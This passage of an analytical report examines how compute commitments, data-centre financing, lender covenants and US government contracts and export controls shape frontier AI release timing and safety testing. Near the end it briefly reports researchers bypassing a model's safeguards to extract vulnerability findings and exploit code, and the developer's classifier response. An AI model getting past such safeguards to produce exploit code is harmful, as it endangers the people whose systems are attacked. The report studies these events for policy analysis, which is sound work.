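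Anthropic would owe all of this money even if it released the model on time, so none of it is a cost of the delay. During the delay, the chips could run experiments or keep serving the models already on sale. When the SpaceX deal began, Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly for inference (running finished models to answer users), according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

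The delay costs Anthropic the profit that the new model would have added. A simple estimate is:

lost margin = months of delay × monthly revenue × extra revenue from the new model (%) × share of that revenue kept as profit

Third-quarter revenue averaged $5.65 billion a month. Nobody outside the company knows how much a new model adds to sales, so the estimate below uses both 10% and 30%. It assumes that the company keeps between 44% and 85% of revenue as profit. The 44% is an analyst's figure from Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* and predates the filing. The 85% is the share of first-half revenue left after the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers.

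| | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to SpaceX on the original terms | $2.5 billion | $3.75 billion |
| Payments to SpaceX at full delivery | $6.2 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Payments on all commitments | $11.6 billion | $17.4 billion |
| Lost margin if the model adds 10% to revenue | $0.5–1.0 billion | $0.7–1.4 billion |
| Lost margin if the model adds 30% to revenue | $1.5–2.9 billion | $2.2–4.3 billion |

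Even the highest estimate of lost margin is less than half of what Anthropic would pay SpaceX over the same 90 days, and about a quarter of what it would pay all its suppliers.

The estimate could be too low, mainly because some customers who leave during a delay won't come back. If customers worth 5% of revenue left for a year, Anthropic would lose another $1.5 billion to $2.9 billion, which could exceed the loss from the delay itself. The estimate could also be too high, because some buyers would wait and Anthropic would use the spare chips for useful research in the meantime. The loss would be smaller still if rivals were delayed too.

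Fixed contracts raise the cost of delay in one respect. A developer that rents chips by the hour pays more for compute as its sales grow, but one with idle chips it has already paid for keeps almost all of the extra revenue as profit. If a model would add 30% to revenue, a 90-day delay costs $2.2 billion at a 44% margin and $5.1 billion at a margin close to 100%. The contracts therefore raise the cost of delay most for a developer that has bought more capacity than it can use.

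### Why ageing chips reward early use

A chip is worth most when it is new. As better chips arrive, the cost of producing an answer falls, competitors cut their prices, and older hardware earns less for the same work. Suppose a block of capacity would earn $100 million this month and 3% less each month after that. Three months later, it would earn about $91 million a month. A developer that left the block idle until then would lose the months when it could have earned the most, and would get no extra months at the end of the lease.

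The chips' owner bears most of this loss under a short rental, but the tenant bears most of it under a long fixed-price lease, because it keeps paying the same rent for hardware that earns less. Kahn notes that Anthropic warns investors it may have to lower its prices.

For now, the shortage of compute is slowing the depreciation of older chips. The SpaceX data centre that Anthropic took over in May 2026 includes H100s, which Nvidia announced in 2022. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. A company that pays extra for more chips is unlikely to have many idle. That could change by the end of the decade if the capacity Anthropic has ordered comes online faster than customer demand grows.

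### Suppliers who are also shareholders and rivals

A supplier with a guaranteed minimum gets that money whether or not its customer has a new model to sell. A supplier that also owns shares in the customer has a stake in its valuation too. Amazon's guaranteed minimum from Anthropic averages about $11 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, Amazon wrote up the value of its stakes in private companies by $12.3 billion, mainly because of Anthropic. That was a gain on paper, but it suggests that Amazon may care more about Anthropic's valuation than about the contract payments. A strong new model would raise that valuation, but a damaging failure would lower it, so the shareholding doesn't clearly favour faster releases.

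Amazon also gives Anthropic a line of credit that opens in stages as Amazon delivers compute. Anthropic doesn't have to release anything to meet this condition.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, invest in it and buy its models, but they also compete with it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about its business that help them compete (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A supplier that wanted to slow Anthropic down could do so without mentioning a release, by giving its own teams the next batch of chips.

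SpaceX is in the most awkward position because it owns xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and Musk has publicly criticised Claude (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026). Either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, so the clause that lets Anthropic stop paying also lets a competitor take back the chips. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight". SpaceX would therefore be most likely to cancel when replacements were hard to find. Notice given in the middle of a training run could delay the model by far more than any safety test.

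Anthropic is reducing its dependence on rivals for compute, but is taking on more fixed payments to do so. The first gigawatt of capacity from AMD should arrive in the first half of 2027. Anthropic has also started to lease data centres through partners who find the sites and the power, an effort it calls Anthropic Direct. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

### When scarce compute holds a release back

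A developer short of chips may be unable to release a model widely. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that Anthropic limited customers' use of Claude Code, its programming tool, before the deal, and that the new capacity let it raise those limits. If a new model needed twice as many chips per answer, the developer would have to choose between serving fewer people, charging more and waiting for its next delivery of chips.

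Contracted compute can arrive late. Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others was behind schedule. Some of Anthropic's suppliers must borrow to buy chips and build data centres, and Radar Digital notes that their capacity could shrink or never arrive if they can no longer get loans.

A model delayed by a shortage of this kind may get no more safety testing than one released on time. Safety tests also need chips, and a company without enough of them may cut back on testing to keep serving paying customers. Starting with fewer users does bring some of the benefits of a staged release.

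Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it chose to delay pre-training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It told investors that such measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. Its compute commitments evidently did not prevent a delay of that length, but the delay came before training began, when the chips could still do other work and there was no finished model to hold back from customers.

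## Private credit and data-centre debt

Much of the computing capacity that developers have promised to pay for has not been built yet. The money to build it is usually borrowed by a special-purpose vehicle, which relies on its tenant's rent to repay the lenders. How much this debt affects when a tenant releases a model depends mostly on where the rent money comes from. Meta can use advertising revenue, but Anthropic has to use revenue from its models or money from investors.

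### Meta's Hyperion deal

Hyperion is a data-centre campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm, would own 80% of the project and Meta 20% (Meta, 2025). They would share about $27 billion of development costs in the same proportions. That sum covers the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the AI chips.

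1. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction to a joint venture. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.
2. Beignet Investor, the special-purpose vehicle on Blue Owl's side, borrowed $27.3 billion by selling bonds. Arroyo and Benitez, in *Meta, Blue Owl seal $30 bn private capital deal*, report that the asset manager Pimco was the main lender. The bonds mature in 2049, and Beignet repays them gradually, so it doesn't face one very large payment at the end.
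3. Meta rents the whole campus. It starts paying on 1 June 2029, and the lease allows for five terms of four years each, according to High Yield Harry, in *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*.
4. Beignet uses the rent to pay the bondholders.

Meta can leave the campus after four years, but the loan lasts until 2049, so its lease alone is weak support for the debt. Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee. It promised to make a capped payment if it leaves during the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much of its value. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits this guarantee with starting a bidding war among lenders.

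The rating agency S&P gave the bonds an A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. The Information reports that S&P's analysts thought the project itself was fairly risky but that Meta's backing lowered the risk. Investors still wanted 6.58% interest, which *Meta's $27 billion bet* (Goldman, 2025) puts close to the rates on "junk" bonds, the debt of companies with weak credit. *Study* (findvalue23) puts the rate on Meta's own 2053 bonds at 5.44%. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $310 million in the first full year. Meta pays this through its rent, and in return it keeps the debt off its balance sheet and can leave early.

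If Beignet repays the bonds in equal yearly amounts over the 20 years of the lease, it needs about $2.5 billion of rent a year. Meta owes this rent even if construction runs late, and it can pay even if its latest model is unpopular. Hyperion's lenders therefore have almost no reason to care when Meta releases a model.

Besides Hyperion, Meta had $182.88 billion of obligations at the end of March 2026 on leases that had not yet begun, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in Meta's quarterly filing to the SEC. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) reports a warning from the rating agency Moody's that leasing on this scale reduces a company's flexibility if the industry changes quickly. Meta's free cash flow is already negative, so it may eventually need its AI products to cover more of their own costs.

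### Who loses if Meta leaves

Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*, which the environmental law group filed over the project's power supply, sets out the order of payment. Beignet would sell the data centre, repay the bonds from the proceeds and keep whatever was left. If the sale brought in less than the bondholders and Blue Owl were due, Meta would pay the difference, up to the cap.

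Suppose Meta leaves after eight years, when Beignet still owes bondholders $20 billion and Blue Owl is due $4 billion. The campus sells for $12 billion, leaving a gap of $12 billion. If the cap on Meta's payment is higher than $12 billion, Meta bears the whole loss. If the cap is $10 billion, the bondholders are still repaid in full and Blue Owl gets $2 billion, half of what it is due. The bondholders lose money only if the sale price and Meta's payment together come to less than $20 billion.

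The rating agencies disagree about how likely Meta is to pay under the guarantee. S&P adds nothing to Meta's debt for it, because an appraiser valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount. David Gonzales of Moody's told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". Moody's view is more convincing if Meta leaves because demand for AI has collapsed, since other tenants would be scarce and the campus would sell for far less than its appraised value.

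Local electricity customers may also bear some risk, because the contract with the power company belongs to Laidley, a subsidiary that Beignet and Meta now own, and Meta itself did not sign it.

### Oracle, CoreWeave and Anthropic's chips

The company behind the Hyperion bonds has a large older business, so its ability to pay is more certain than that of the companies behind other AI debt.

Oracle plans to run a campus in Washtenaw County, Michigan, for OpenAI. On 17 December 2025 it confirmed that Blue Owl, its partner on earlier sites, would not put equity into the project. Oracle's shares fell, although Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025) describes the financing as otherwise largely on course. The project evidently continued without Blue Owl. By April 2026 the investment firm Blackstone had joined the developer Related Digital as a sponsor,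 and their vehicle was preparing to sell $14 billion of notes. The rating agency KBRA (2026) gave the notes a preliminary rating of BBB, four notches below Hyperion's A+.

KBRA's rating of the notes depends on Oracle, which guarantees the rent. If OpenAI could not pay Oracle, Oracle would still owe the landlord. On average, the rent exceeds the debt payments by only about 13%, and KBRA could lower the rating if Oracle's credit worsened. Oracle was rated two notches above junk in early 2026, according to IFR. Oracle therefore has a strong interest in OpenAI's revenue, and more reason than the noteholders to worry about a weak or late model.

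CoreWeave, a cloud company that borrows to buy chips and rents them to AI developers, has no large older business to fall back on. It reported $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June 2026, and by October the data provider LSEG put the figure at about $50 billion. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) reports that bonds CoreWeave sold in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15% by mid-October. The annual cost of insuring its debt reached about 12% of the insured amount, according to a Reuters report in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). A company that has to borrow at such rates will probably buy fewer chips or charge its customers more.

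The deal that depends most directly on a developer finances Anthropic's chips. In June 2026 the chip designer Broadcom (2026) and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced $35 billion of financing for more than a gigawatt of computing capacity for Anthropic. A special-purpose vehicle borrows the money, buys racks of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The announcement left out Broadcom's guarantee, but Broadcom's quarterly report puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion. The report refers to Anthropic only as "a customer". *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, identifies the customer by comparing the filings of the companies involved.

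Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the $34.5 billion of debt, and that most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75%. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee, is last in line for repayment and pays 8.5%. The gap of 2.75 percentage points is the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be worth to investors, because part of the gap compensates them for being last in line.

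If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers what the guaranteed lenders are still owed, up to its limit. The resale value of used AI chips is uncertain. They would probably be sold when AI companies were struggling, which is when buyers would pay least.

The vehicle's debt is only about a quarter larger than Hyperion's, but Anthropic has five years to pay it off instead of twenty. At an average interest rate of about 6%, repaying all of it through the lease would take about $8 billion a year once all the racks are running, or an eighth of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic could use the cash from its listing to keep paying through a long release delay, which a developer with the same lease and little cash could not do.

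| Debt | Who pays the rent | Who covers a default | Interest or rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, $27.3 billion | Meta | Meta's parent guarantee on the rent, and a capped payment if it leaves | 6.58%, A+ |
| Michigan campus, $14 billion | Oracle's cloud subsidiary | Oracle | BBB (preliminary) |
| Anthropic's chips, guaranteed part, $30 billion | Anthropic | Broadcom, up to $29 billion | 5.75% on $24 billion |
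| Anthropic's chips, unguaranteed part, $4.5 billion | Anthropic | Nobody | 8.5% |
| Lake Mariner, a site for Anthropic, $3.2 billion | Fluidstack, a data-centre company | Google, in part, once each lease begins | 7.75% |

### What lenders ask for

Lenders protect themselves mainly through the lease. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing from a law firm that worked on both the Hyperion and Michigan deals, lists the terms that raise a bond's rating:

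- The lease should last long enough to repay the debt without depending on a renewal.
- The tenant should have no right to leave simply because it wants to.
- The tenant should pay for taxes, insurance and maintenance, so that the landlord receives a predictable rent.
- A parent company with good credit should guarantee the rent, and should give that guarantee when the lease is signed, not later.
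- The tenant should need consent before passing the lease to a financially weaker company.

Hyperion departs from this list by letting Meta leave every four years, which is why it needed the additional guarantee.

Loan agreements also contain covenants, which are promises the lender can enforce. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* reports that data-centre loans increasingly combine financial covenants with cash sweeps, which direct spare cash to repaying the debt. Some lenders pay out in stages. Those financing Anthropic's chips do so in about 16 instalments, as the racks arrive.

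The published terms of these deals contain nothing about releasing a model, reaching a level of capability or spending on safety. The full loan agreements are mostly private, so such a clause could exist, but lenders have a good reason not to want one. They value the rent because the tenant owes it regardless of what happens, and a lease that depended on a successful launch would be worse security for a loan.

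The closest thing to a performance condition is in an April 2026 Broadcom filing about a further 3.5 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic, starting in 2027. In the text reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, Broadcom tells investors that Anthropic's use of this capacity depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success". This is a warning that Anthropic may need less than planned. It sets no date or sales target and gives no lender a right to demand a product.

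Anthropic may soon deal more directly with lenders. In August 2026 it was arranging a credit line of more than $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*. Banks often require such borrowers to keep their debt or cash within agreed limits. A developer close to breaching one of these limits would have a reason to bring in revenue before the lender next checks them, even if the agreement did not mention its models.

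### How rent could affect a release date

Anthropic uses money from its customers to pay the vehicle rent for its chips, and the vehicle uses that rent to pay the lenders. Pressure to release a model is most likely to arise at Anthropic, which owes a fixed rent even if sales fall. If an older model is losing customers when the rent is due, Anthropic's managers can see that a new one would help, even if the lenders never ask for a launch.

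At OpenAI's Michigan site, Oracle is the intermediary between OpenAI and the lenders. If OpenAI missed a payment, Oracle could absorb the loss for a while or rent the capacity to another customer. But if investors began to doubt OpenAI, Oracle would pay more for its next loan, and it might then ask OpenAI for firmer payment commitments or slow construction. That would strain OpenAI's finances long before any bondholder went unpaid.

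Refinancing could affect release timing more sharply than rent, because it has a deadline. Many construction loans last only until a data centre is running, and the borrower then has to replace them. EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Moody's has drawn attention to loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029. A landlord would like its tenant to have strong sales shortly before it negotiates a new loan, and a developer about to sign another lease might also want strong sales beforehand. This is an inference from how the loans work, and none of the reports on these deals describes a developer moving a launch for that reason.

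### Lending in late 2026

Lenders were still financing AI projects in October and November 2026 but charging riskier borrowers more. Credit analysts now track AI-linked debt as a separate category, according to The Information's *AI Data Center Debt Is Showing Up Everywhere*. James Martin, a strategist at the bank SMBC, told Reuters that investors remained comfortable with projects far from completion but were "demanding more compensation" for them. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, described nervous lenders, high interest rates and a credit-rating provision in a deal for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway. Even Meta's borrowing has become more expensive, and Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* points to the higher cost of a later financing vehicle for a Texas site.

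Higher rates have not yet stopped the expansion. In August, before CoreWeave's bonds fell in October, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. It based this on the nearly $50 billion that investors had lent for a programme Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom was also in talks in August to raise more than $60 billion of further debt to fund chips for Anthropic and others.

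Official decisions have mostly made this lending easier. The Next Web reports that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, agreed in August that data-centre securitisations (bonds backed by rents or loans) fall outside the risk-retention rules. Congress introduced those rules after the 2008 financial crisis to make whoever packages loans for sale keep part of the risk. Without them, sellers can pass on all the risk and have less reason to check whether a data centre's tenants can pay. The investment firm Carlyle, which thinks private credit could supply about $1 trillion of the AI build-out, has urged lenders to limit how much they lend to the sector before it grows further.

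If lenders do pull back, the first effect will probably be slower AI development. Gardizy reports in *OpenAI's AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag* that OpenAI's plan to make its own chips with Broadcom ran into an $18 billion financing problem. A financing shortage like this delays models that developers have yet to train, but it may hasten the release of finished ones, because a developer that can no longer borrow needs revenue sooner.

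### Whether lenders would rather wait

Lenders have more reason than shareholders to be cautious. An investor who holds Anthropic's 8.5% debt earns the same interest whether the company's revenue rises by a tenth or triples, but could lose much of the loan if a dangerous model led to lawsuits or a government ban, or drove away many customers.

Suppose a developer can launch a model now with a 5% chance of an incident bad enough to make it default, or spend three more months testing and cut that chance to 1%. If a default would cost lenders half their money, waiting reduces their expected loss from 2.5% of the loan to 0.5%. As long as the developer has enough cash for the rent, the delay costs only the shareholders, who give up three months of extra profit.

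This argument holds for a developer with plenty of cash but weakens as the cash runs out. If the developer can't pay its April rent without new sales, a lender may prefer a risky launch in February to an almost certain default.

Guarantees also weaken lenders' incentive to monitor safety. Most of the lenders for Anthropic's chips can seek payment from Broadcom if Anthropic stops paying, so they have little reason to study how Anthropic tests its models. Broadcom does have a reason, because it could lose up to $29 billion, but it also earns more when Anthropic buys more chips. Campbell and Pau describe the guarantee as a risky way for Broadcom to increase demand for its products. The lenders without a guarantee have the strongest interest in caution, but they hold only 13% of the debt.

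Lenders also care about fewer harms than the public does, because a model that helped criminals or injured people outside the company would matter to them only if the damage reduced the developer's ability to pay. A lender that wanted more testing would have no vote on a launch and would have to negotiate a covenant requiring it before lending. Lenders already require insurance and maintenance for the buildings they finance. They could also require a developer to follow its own safety framework, but no published term in these deals does so.

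## Government contracts and government pressure

Lenders have published no terms that affect when a developer releases a model. The Pentagon comes closer to setting such terms, because it has made quick delivery of new models a main criterion for buying them. But its contracts bring developers little money, and in the clearest case so far of the US government affecting a release, it held the model back.

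### How a government buys AI

A US agency can buy access to a finished model at a price that a central purchasing office has negotiated. It can also pay a developer to build a system for the agency's needs, usually starting with a prototype. Either way, officials normally have to test the system and grant it an authority to operate, a formal decision that it is secure enough for the network it will run on. A commercial customer can start using a new model the day it comes out, but an agency may wait months for this approval.

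Several terms in such a contract can affect speed or safety:

- The ceiling is the most the agency may spend. It is not a promise to spend that much.
- Delivery terms set how soon the agency receives a new model.
- Acceptance terms set which tests the model must pass first.
- Use terms set what the agency may do with the model, and whether the developer's own usage policy applies.
- Termination terms let the agency end the contract, either because the supplier has failed to perform or because the agency no longer wants the work.

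The delivery terms matter most for release timing. A fixed delivery date for an unfinished model would put direct pressure on testing, but a deadline counted from the model's public sale would not, because the developer chooses when that sale begins. Agencies may also hurry to spend a budget before it expires, as they do in other fields, but this mainly brings the purchase forward.

### What the contracts are worth

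In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. According to *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies* (Intelligence Community News), the developers would build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, for a range of military work. The contracts run for two years (Bowden, 2025, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*), so each company could earn at most about $100 million a year on average.

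| Company or division | Revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $124 billion a year, at the third-quarter 2026 rate | 0.08% |
| Anthropic | $68 billion a year, at the third-quarter 2026 rate | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion in 2025 | 0.8% |
| SpaceX's AI segment, which includes xAI | $3.2 billion in 2025 | 3.1% |

Anthropic now earns the full two-year ceiling of its Pentagon contract in little more than a day. The contracts were larger relative to company revenue when the Pentagon awarded them, especially for xAI, but even in xAI's case, 3% of revenue is a weak reason to change the launch date of a model it also sells to other customers.

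Developers have also sold to civilian agencies for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates prices for the federal government, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer agencies a year of their products for $1. Google then offered its own products for 47 cents per agency. xAI had already opened its products to every federal department when it won its Pentagon award, according to *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (Axios, 2025). In September it set a price of 42 cents.

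At these prices, the developers can't have been seeking immediate revenue. They may have wanted federal employees to get used to their products before agencies started paying full price, or wanted goodwill in Washington. Either aim gives a developer some reason to keep its products competitive, but not to release a model by a particular date.

A developer in a dispute with the government stands to lose more than the value of its contracts. The Pentagon can restrict what its contractors use, and other departments can restrict whom a developer sells to. Anthropic faced both kinds of restriction in 2026.

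### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, set out what it wants from developers in a strategy memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange deliveries so that it can deploy the latest models "within 30 days of public release", and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases. He also gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

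The 30 days start when the developer releases the model to the public, so a developer can delay the release for more tests without missing the target. It could still lose business to a faster rival. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical developers, both supply the Pentagon and plan to launch on 1 May, but Alder tests for six more weeks and launches on 12 June. Alder meets the target by getting its model to the Pentagon by 12 July, but military staff have been using Birch's model since 31 May.

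Alder could lose some funding because of those six weeks. Hegseth wants the department to decide which AI projects to keep based mainly on how much people use them and how much they help. He also wants suppliers to build systems whose components the department can replace at commercial speed. Alder already faces the same pressure from ordinary customers, who can switch to Birch and who spend far more than the department.

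The target is more likely to shorten the government's own checks, which happen after a launch. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which might mean how well a model follows its operators' intentions or how well the department's offices agree. If he meant the first, he was telling his staff to accept less reliable models to get them sooner.

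President Trump extended the policy to other national security agencies in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay" and to change their purchasing within 120 days so that staff don't have weaker models than the public. It also orders new standard methods for testing AI systems. Like Hegseth, Trump told agencies to keep up with what the public can already use, and did not ask developers to release models sooner.

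One of his requirements could make a model harder to repair after release. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier shouldn't be able to switch off a weapon during a war. But a developer that found a dangerous fault in a closed model the military relied on would also need approval before repairing or withdrawing it, and officials might prefer a faulty system to none in the middle of an operation. A developer that expects to need permission for repairs has a stronger reason to find faults before release.

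### The dispute over permitted uses

"Any lawful use" means that a military use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, with no higher standard for machines, as Defense One (2026) explains. Anthropic wanted two exceptions. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the appeal court's opinion as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dispute then moved quickly:

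- 24 February 2026: Hegseth met Dario Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses by 27 February.
- 26 February: Anthropic refused.
- 27 February: Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.
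- August: a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk unlawful.
- 25 September: the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld another designation by two votes to one.
- 13 October: Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The Pentagon had relied on two legal bases, which led to two court cases, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Washington court considered a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Its majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. The ruling supports restrictions on the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors doing Pentagon work, but it doesn't stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers.

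In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile. It also argues that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) found no government response to the petition by the following day.

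Hegseth's demand concerned what the military could do with models Anthropic was already selling. He did not ask Anthropic to launch a model sooner or test it less. The dispute is therefore evidence of pressure to give up limits on use, which are one kind of safeguard, but not of pressure on release dates.

It is also a rare public record of how a developer responded when a customer threatened to leave. Anthropic gave up a contract worth up to $200 million, and put its business with defence contractors at risk, to keep two prohibitions. But the sum was small for Anthropic, and its reputation for caution among its other customers and staff may have been worth more than the contract. A company that earned a third of its revenue from the Pentagon might have accepted the terms.

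The court ruling could later affect release dates. Anthropic told the court that if the decision stands, US companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. No request for a model before its tests are complete is on public record, but a developer aware of this risk may be less willing to refuse if the Pentagon makes one.

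### Government testing before release

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests some developers' models before release under voluntary agreements. In 2026 the White House tried to make this testing more regular, and the main dispute was over how many days the government should get for it.

An early draft of the president's order allowed up to 90 days, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May but then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump explained that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead in AI (quoted in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). On 2 June he signed a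 version that allowed 30 days.

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design the process. A developer can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on the model's abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for new models.

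How much this delays a launch depends on the developer's own schedule. If Alder already plans six weeks of final testing, officials can work alongside its staff for the last 30 days without delaying the launch. If Birch plans only two weeks and offers the full 30 days, it launches 16 days late. The order would therefore slow hasty developers more than careful ones, except that hasty developers are also the most likely to decline. Birch could also take part but offer only five days, because 30 is the maximum.

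The order's focus on cyberattacks also limits it. A model could pass the government's tests and still have dangerous abilities in biology or pursue goals nobody intended, and the testers would not necessarily have looked for either.

### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licences under its testing process, and ten days later his Commerce Secretary used a different law to require a licence. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

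On 12 June, Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before it could give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text quoted by News Times (2026). He used an "is-informed letter", which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a general rule. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which describes the action as unprecedented. On 18 June, members of the House wrote to Lutnick, identifying the legal authority as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and asking what the action means for other AI developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

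Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick described the intervening work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

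The two sides give different accounts of why this happened. An unnamed official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer defences. It isn't clear whether the request came before or after the launch. If the official is right, a developer known for caution declined a government request to pause, and officials then compelled it to do so.

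Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) doesn't mention a request to pause. It traces the order to a report by Amazon's researchers, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models on the market could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but others can easily repeat the comparison. If its findings are correct, the government stopped sales of a model over something customers could already do with older ones.

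The process was unusually quick. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A fast decision can stop a dangerous model before much harm occurs, but it leaves less time to find out how dangerous the model is.

In response to the restrictions, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with technical staff to help with the tests and "a significant compute allocation". These measures add to its safety investment, although Anthropic gave no amounts and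 some of them extend existing work. It had already doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before the launch.

The evidence of causation is stronger here than in any of the financing deals. The order came before the new classifier, the classifier addressed the exact fault that had prompted the order, and Anthropic itself links the two. Anthropic responded to the government's power over exports, not its position as a customer, since the Pentagon had already told its staff to stop using Claude.

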